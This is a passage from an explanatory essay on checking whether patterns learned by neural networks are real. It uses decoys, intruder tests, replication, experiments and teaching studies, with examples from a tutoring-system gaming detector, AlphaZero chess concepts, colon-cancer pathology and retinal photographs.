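These estimates are imprecise when there are few decoys. If the expert approves none of 20, the true approval rate for meaningless patterns could still be as high as 14%, because an expert with that rate would have about a 5% chance of rejecting all 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). If 30% of patterns are valid and the expert approves 90% of those, a 14% rate would mean that about 73% of approvals are correct. Lowering the upper limit to 5% would take about 60 decoys with no approvals, which would add two hours to the interview at two minutes each.

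Comparisons between learned patterns and decoys are also uncertain. If an expert approves 70% of 40 learned patterns and 50% of 20 decoys, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to 46 percentage points, which includes zero. A fuller version of the salmon test would use 20 networks trained on shuffled labels. The expert would review ten patterns from each, along with ten from the real network, for a total of 210 patterns, or seven hours at two minutes each. The result would reach p = 0.048 only if the expert approved more patterns from the real network than from any of the others.

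### Asking which part does not belong

Another way to use decoys is to have people look for them, instead of asking whether a pattern makes sense. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested whether people could make sense of topic models, which are programs that sort the words in a collection of documents into topics. The researchers took the five most probable words in a topic, added a sixth from elsewhere, and asked people to find the intruder. In a list of *dog*, *cat*, *horse*, *apple*, *pig* and *cow*, most people readily pick *apple*. If the topic has no clear meaning, they have to guess and will be right about one time in six.

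The intruder had to be improbable in the topic but probable in another, so that people would not reject it just for being rare. Chang and colleagues also removed names of people and places, because early trials had required too much general knowledge. They tested three kinds of model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, on 8,447 articles from the *New York Times* and 10,000 from Wikipedia. Eight online workers, who needed no special knowledge, completed each set of ten tasks.

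The model that was generally best at predicting the words in new documents did worst with the human judges. Good predictions therefore don't show that a model's parts make sense to people.

In the gaming interview, the interviewer could show the expert a learned pattern with one extra feature added and ask the expert to find it. An average pattern has 12 features, so a guess would be right about one time in 13. An expert who has just approved the pattern but cannot find the extra feature probably responded to a general impression of guessing and haste, or to only one or two features. As with the topic words, the extra feature should be common in other patterns and possible in the action where it appears.

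An expert cannot do well on this task by being generous. But the task measures whether the features fit together in the expert's mind, not whether the pattern indicates gaming. A valid new pattern may contain a feature that looks odd, and the expert may pick it as the intruder. In one topic from the *New York Times*, seven of the eight workers chose *taxis* as the word that did not belong among a set of political words, although the model had assigned it to that topic. Taxis may well be a regular subject of New York politics, in which case the workers rejected the most informative word in the list.

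### When experts agree for the same bad reason

Agreement among seven of eight people is stronger evidence if their mistakes are independent. Suppose again that 30% of the patterns are valid, and that each of three experts approves 90% of the valid ones and half of the meaningless ones. If they judge independently, all three will approve 73% of the valid patterns and 12.5% of the meaningless ones. A pattern with three approvals then has a 71% chance of being valid, compared with 44% after one approval. If the experts always make the same mistakes, the second and third approvals add no information and the chance remains 44%.

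Experts in a small field are unlikely to judge patterns independently, because they read the same papers, use the same coding schemes and often learn to code from one another. If two coders both approve every pattern that includes a search for the bottom-out hint and reject all others, their Cohen's kappa will be 1 whether the rule is good or bad, since kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for shared beliefs. The panel in the study by Lang and colleagues included several professions, but its members' shared knowledge of portable X-rays led them to expect the wrong effect of collarbone position.

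Decoys can reveal some of the mistakes that experts share, because every approval of a decoy is a mistake. If three experts each approve 10 of the same 20 decoys and their errors are independent, we would expect only two or three decoys to be approved by all three. If all three approve the same ten, they share a habit, and researchers should count their three verdicts as little more than one. The transcripts for those ten decoys may also show the habit, for example if every expert mentions the bottom-out hint.

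It helps to choose experts who learned about gaming in different ways. A classroom teacher, a coder of log files and a former student who used to game the tutor would have different reasons for approving a pattern. They would probably agree less often than three coders from the same laboratory, partly because of gaps in what each of them knows. But when they did agree, a shared coding habit would be a less likely explanation.

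## Testing an approved pattern without relying on the expert's opinion

Experts with different backgrounds can still be wrong together, so an approved pattern is only a hypothesis. Researchers can check it in four ways that don't depend on how convincing it sounds:

| Test | What a pass makes unlikely | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the pattern's own precision on new clips | It fitted the training clips by chance | A quirk that old and new clips share |
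| Repeat this with another tutor and another coder | It depends on one program or one person's labelling habit | A common cause that operates everywhere |
| Change something on purpose and watch the result | A common cause explains the association | Whether the result holds outside the experiment |
| Teach the pattern to people and measure their performance | People cannot recognise or use it | Whether the lesson helped for some other reason |

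### One pattern on new clips

Pinto and Paquette scored single patterns only on the training clips. A good pattern to test first would be the one in which a student searches for the last hint, makes a new wrong guess, and then repeats that guess without reading the error message. One reason to test it is that it sounds convincing.

Before looking at any new clips, the researchers should decide the details of the test, including the required features, the rules that compute them, the number of matches to collect and the result that would count as failure. If they adjust any of these afterwards, the new clips have in effect become training clips.

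Suppose the pattern matches one clip in 500. The 2,170 held-out clips would contain about four matches, and finding 30 would take about 15,000 clips, more than the whole dataset. A coder would not need to label all 15,000, because precision depends only on the clips that match. A program can search unlabelled logs for 30 matches, which a coder then labels, mixed with other clips, without knowing the pattern.

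If the coder marks 15 of the 30 as gaming, the precision is 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.33 to 0.67. If the coder marked 5 of 10, the interval would run from 0.24 to 0.76.

A pattern unrelated to gaming would be right about 6% of the time, or in roughly two of 30 matches. It would have about a 3% chance of being right in five or more, so five is a reasonable pass mark for one pattern chosen in advance. But if researchers tested 132 such patterns, about four would pass. Raising the mark to eight would cut the chance that any of them passes to about 4%.

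Beating 6% is also too easy because gaming usually involves wrong answers, so clips that match almost any pattern requiring two wrong answers will be gaming more often than clips picked at random. A harder comparison is with near misses, which here are clips in which the student read the error message before repeating the guess. If 15 of 30 matches are gaming and only 6 of 30 near misses are, the difference is 30 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 7 to 53. If instead 14 of the near misses are gaming, the pattern may still help a detector, but there is no evidence that skipping the message matters.

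These calculations treat the clips as independent, but clips from the same student are not. Two students with an odd habit could produce all 30 matches. The new clips should therefore come from students who are not in the training data, with a limit on the number from each student.

### The same pattern in another tutor

Testing the pattern with new students and a new coder removes some quirks of the original data, but not those that come from Cognitive Tutor Algebra itself, whose hints and error messages shape what students do.

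Researchers have already moved gaming detectors between programs. In a 2015 study that Pinto and Paquette summarise, Paquette, Baker and colleagues found that the expert patterns generalised better across learning environments than an older machine-learned model built without the expert's knowledge. In 2017, Paquette and Baker compared how often the expert patterns occurred in different places and found that gaming varied more with the learning environment than with the student population. A second school that uses the same tutor would therefore probably be an easy test to pass.

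None of this shows that the readable network would work for other tutors, since Pinto and Paquette report its performance for only one. The expert helped define its features, which may help its patterns carry over. But training determined how those features were combined, and a pattern with 12 requirements can depend on a tutor's design in more ways than a pattern with five.

Someone also has to translate the pattern to fit another tutor. If that tutor's hints never reveal the answer, "searching for the bottom-out hint" has no equivalent there, so finding no matches would not refute the pattern.

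Lower precision would not necessarily refute it either, because precision falls when gaming is rarer. Suppose a pattern occurs in 10% of gaming clips and 0.6% of the others. If 6% of clips are gaming, its precision is

(0.06 × 0.10) / (0.06 × 0.10 + 0.94 × 0.006) ≈ 0.52

If only 2% of clips are gaming, the same calculation gives 0.25, although the pattern separates gaming from honest work exactly as well. A fairer comparison uses the likelihood ratio, which is the pattern's rate among gaming clips divided by its rate among the others. The ratio is about 17 in both tutors. A ratio near 1 in the second tutor would mean the pattern had failed there. To estimate the ratio, researchers need labels for a random sample of clips that do not match, as well as for those that do.

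Medical researchers can also test whether a pattern adds anything to what doctors already measure. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* used features that a network learned from images of colorectal tumours to predict whether the cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. The score was the probability of ranking a random patient with spread above a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The learned features alone scored 0.638. In an external validation set, adding them to six known clinical and tissue variables significantly improved predictions, and the combination scored 0.740. The features are weak predictors by themselves, but they add information that the six variables miss.

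### Changing something on purpose

Replication cannot rule out a common cause that is present in every setting, such as weak algebra skills that lead students both to ask for hints and to game the system. An experiment can rule it out if it changes the right variable.

The easiest test is to change the model. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues did this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They found directions in its internal activity that corresponded to known strategic themes, such as vacating a square for another piece. When they pushed the activity along one of these directions, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme. The gain was largest for the directions that had best identified their theme in unseen positions.

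This shows that AlphaZero uses the directions, just as swapping markers between X-rays showed that networks used the markers. We can learn about chess from the experiment only because AlphaZero plays chess so well. The equivalent edit to the gaming network would be pointless, since we can already read what it requires from its filters.

Researchers could test whether a pattern reflects gaming by changing the reward for gaming rather than blocking a behaviour. For example, a tutor could randomly assign half the students to a version whose last hint shows a similar worked example instead of the answer. Those students would no longer have a reason to race through the hints for the answer. The pattern should become rarer in that version if it reflects gaming, but stay about as common if it comes from honest slips.

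Random assignment makes the two groups roughly equal in algebra and everything else. The result could still mislead, because students may take several problems to notice that the last hint has changed, and honest students who relied on it may become more confused and make more errors. Counting ordinary wrong answers too would help, since a rise in those would suggest that the change had made the work harder.

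### Four grandmasters and a chess program

People who learn a real pattern should get better at something. AlphaZero is unusually well suited to testing this because it plays chess better than any human and did not learn from human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues report in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the journal version of the same research, that four grandmasters tried to learn concepts extracted from AlphaZero.

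Each concept began as a direction **v** in AlphaZero's internal activity. The researchers compared the line of play that the program preferred with worse lines it had considered, and required at each step *t* that

**v** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ⁻

Here **z**ₜ⁺ is the internal activity on the preferred line and **z**ₜ⁻ is the activity on a worse one. The direction therefore represents something that the preferred line has more of. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Among the qualifying directions, they looked for one that used few components.

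To test each candidate concept, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. They kept the concept only if this version had seldom chosen the right moves before training and then improved on unseen examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns of activity from human games could reconstruct those concepts about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

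Each grandmaster first attempted 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each concept. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Puzzles were randomly assigned to the first or final round. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
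| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues give the average gain as 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The published counts imply a larger standard error, at least about 0.32 if the concepts are independent. At 0.32, the gain would still be statistically significant, but much less secure.

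The larger problem is that the study had no control group of grandmasters. The participants may have improved because they had warmed up, or because they had learned to expect strange moves from this set of puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, though they argue that top players look for unobvious ideas anyway. They did include a control for the weaker version of AlphaZero, which improved much less after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games than after training on positions that illustrated the concept. They could have made the same comparison for people by showing some grandmasters random positions with AlphaZero's continuations.

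A strong player can also take inspiration from a machine without picking up any pattern the machine has learned. In The Gradient's *Reading the Tea Leaves*, grandmaster Matthew Sadler recalls an idea that world champion Magnus Carlsen's assistant said came from thinking about AlphaZero. The idea may have been good, but Sadler had never seen AlphaZero play anything like it, and the people had come up with it themselves.

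The grandmasters' comments suggest that an expert can approve of a pattern without having learned it. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson, studied the rest of its plan, and remarked, "Seems convincing to me," but then rejected AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle on the same concept. Schut and colleagues conclude that this player had probably not learned the concept. In other cases, grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one, so the scores may understate what some of them had learned.

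This procedure, unlike an interview, works for patterns nobody can put into words. The grandmasters never saw a name or definition for any concept. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a small pawn advance, which weakened the opposing king enough to make a queen sacrifice work several moves later. The grandmaster, who had chosen a natural developing move instead, solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson and two of four after it. Provoking a weakness is an old idea in chess, and the researchers describe only its combination with the long-term sacrifice as potentially new.

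### Teaching doctors what a network found

In chess, agreement with AlphaZero is a sensible measure of what experts have learned. In most fields, measuring learning by agreement with the network that supplied the pattern would be circular, so researchers need an outcome that the network did not produce, such as patient survival in pathology.

Google Research's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) describes how a network learned to predict the course of colon cancer from tissue images, without researchers specifying which features to use. The researchers then examined what the network relied on and identified a pattern of tumour cells beside fat, which they called the tumour adipose feature. In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning-Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (2023), L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues tested whether pathologists could learn to see it. The pathologists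 scored an independent dataset of archived cases from 2013 to 2015. Their scores were reproducible and separated patients at higher and lower risk.

The lack of an untaught control group matters less here than in the chess study, because the main comparison is between patients with different scores. A pathologist's expectations or extra effort cannot easily make a feature predict survival in old records. But the comparison does not show whether knowing the feature helps pathologists judge a patient's outlook, since they might already get the same information from other signs.

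Other pathologists had described areas where tumour cells touch fat cells with no supporting tissue between them, and found that these areas predicted worse outcomes. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* compares this feature with the network's and finds striking similarities. Because the pathologists described theirs without looking at the network's output, their agreement is stronger evidence that the pattern is real than approval from someone who had just seen that output. It also weakens any claim that only a machine could have found the pattern.

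The reason for the association remains uncertain. *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* suggests several possibilities, including obesity, harmful effects of fat cells near the tumour, and an irregular growing edge. It also warns that differences in treatment could have affected the results. Researchers cannot test this directly with an experiment, because they cannot assign patients to have tumours that touch fat.

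A dose–response relationship can provide indirect evidence. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, a meta-analysis of the human-observed feature, reports that patients with a widespread tumour adipose feature were at higher risk than those with only a little of it. Contact with fat may raise the risk, or contact and risk may both increase as a tumour becomes more aggressive. All the studies in the meta-analysis were retrospective.

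### Telling sex from a photograph of the retina

The clearest evidence that practitioners did not know a pattern comes from a task with little clinical use. Eye doctors seldom need to identify a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, but a network can do it. *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute, 2024) describes how a team that included Oruç examined such a network to find out which features it used.

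The team then trained 26 ophthalmologists to recognise the features. Before the training, they did no better than chance, or than 31 people without their expertise. After it, they scored 2.63 standard deviations higher, a very large effect. Their scores before training suggest that the features were new to them, because ophthalmologists who had been responding to the features without being able to describe them should have beaten chance when asked to guess.

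The comparison with non-experts shows that ordinary clinical experience had not taught ophthalmologists to tell the sexes apart. But a control for the training would require a second group of ophthalmologists who practise on the same photographs without being taught the features. If they improved as much, practice alone could explain the gain, perhaps because they had noticed some other difference between the images.

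Separate research suggests that people can find the relevant information. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, people assessed characteristics such as the shape of the optic disc and the path of an artery, and a statistical formula used their assessments to identify sex correctly 77.9% of the time. The formula combined the assessments, so the result does not show that a person could do as well by looking.

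A teaching test for gaming could include the controls that these studies lacked. Teachers would label some clips, then be randomly assigned to three groups. One group would learn an approved pattern, another a decoy of the same length, and the third would spend the same time practising. Afterwards, everyone would label new clips from another tutor. If the first group improved more than the other two, the pattern itself probably helped. To have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of half a standard deviation between two groups, the test would need about 64 teachers in each.

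If the correct answers came from the original expert, teachers who learned that expert's labelling habit would appear to have become better at recognising gaming. Labels from coders who had never seen the patterns would be better. Evidence from the students, such as private reports of when they had been trying to get answers without doing the work, would be better still, although some students would not admit it.

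### Whether approval predicts success

A study of research ideas gives some reason to doubt that experts' verdicts are useful even for deciding which patterns to test first. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang started with language-processing research ideas from human experts and a language model, which expert reviewers had already rated. They recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas. Each spent more than 100 hours doing so and wrote a short paper, which experts reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from.

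Scores for the language model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas, erasing the model's initial lead. The final scores were also expert opinions, but the reviewers now had experimental results to consider. Judging an idea on paper is quite like judging a learned pattern in an interview, because the expert has to imagine how it would work out. The comparison is imperfect, since a network's pattern has at least fitted some data.

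For gaming, researchers could test whether the expert's verdicts predict which patterns hold up by applying both approved and rejected patterns to new clips. Suppose the approved patterns match 200 clips, of which 90 (45%) are gaming, and the rejected patterns match 150, of which 30 (20%) are. The difference of 25 percentage points would suggest that the verdicts are predictive. If instead 60 of the 150 (40%) were gaming, the difference would be only five points, with a confidence interval from about −5 to 15, and the interview would have given little guidance.

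Researchers should also make this comparison separately for patterns that detect gaming missed by the 13 expert patterns, because good verdicts on familiar signs could hide poor ones on new signs. If a rejected pattern predicts gaming among new students and in a second tutor, researchers should return to the transcript to find out why the expert rejected it.
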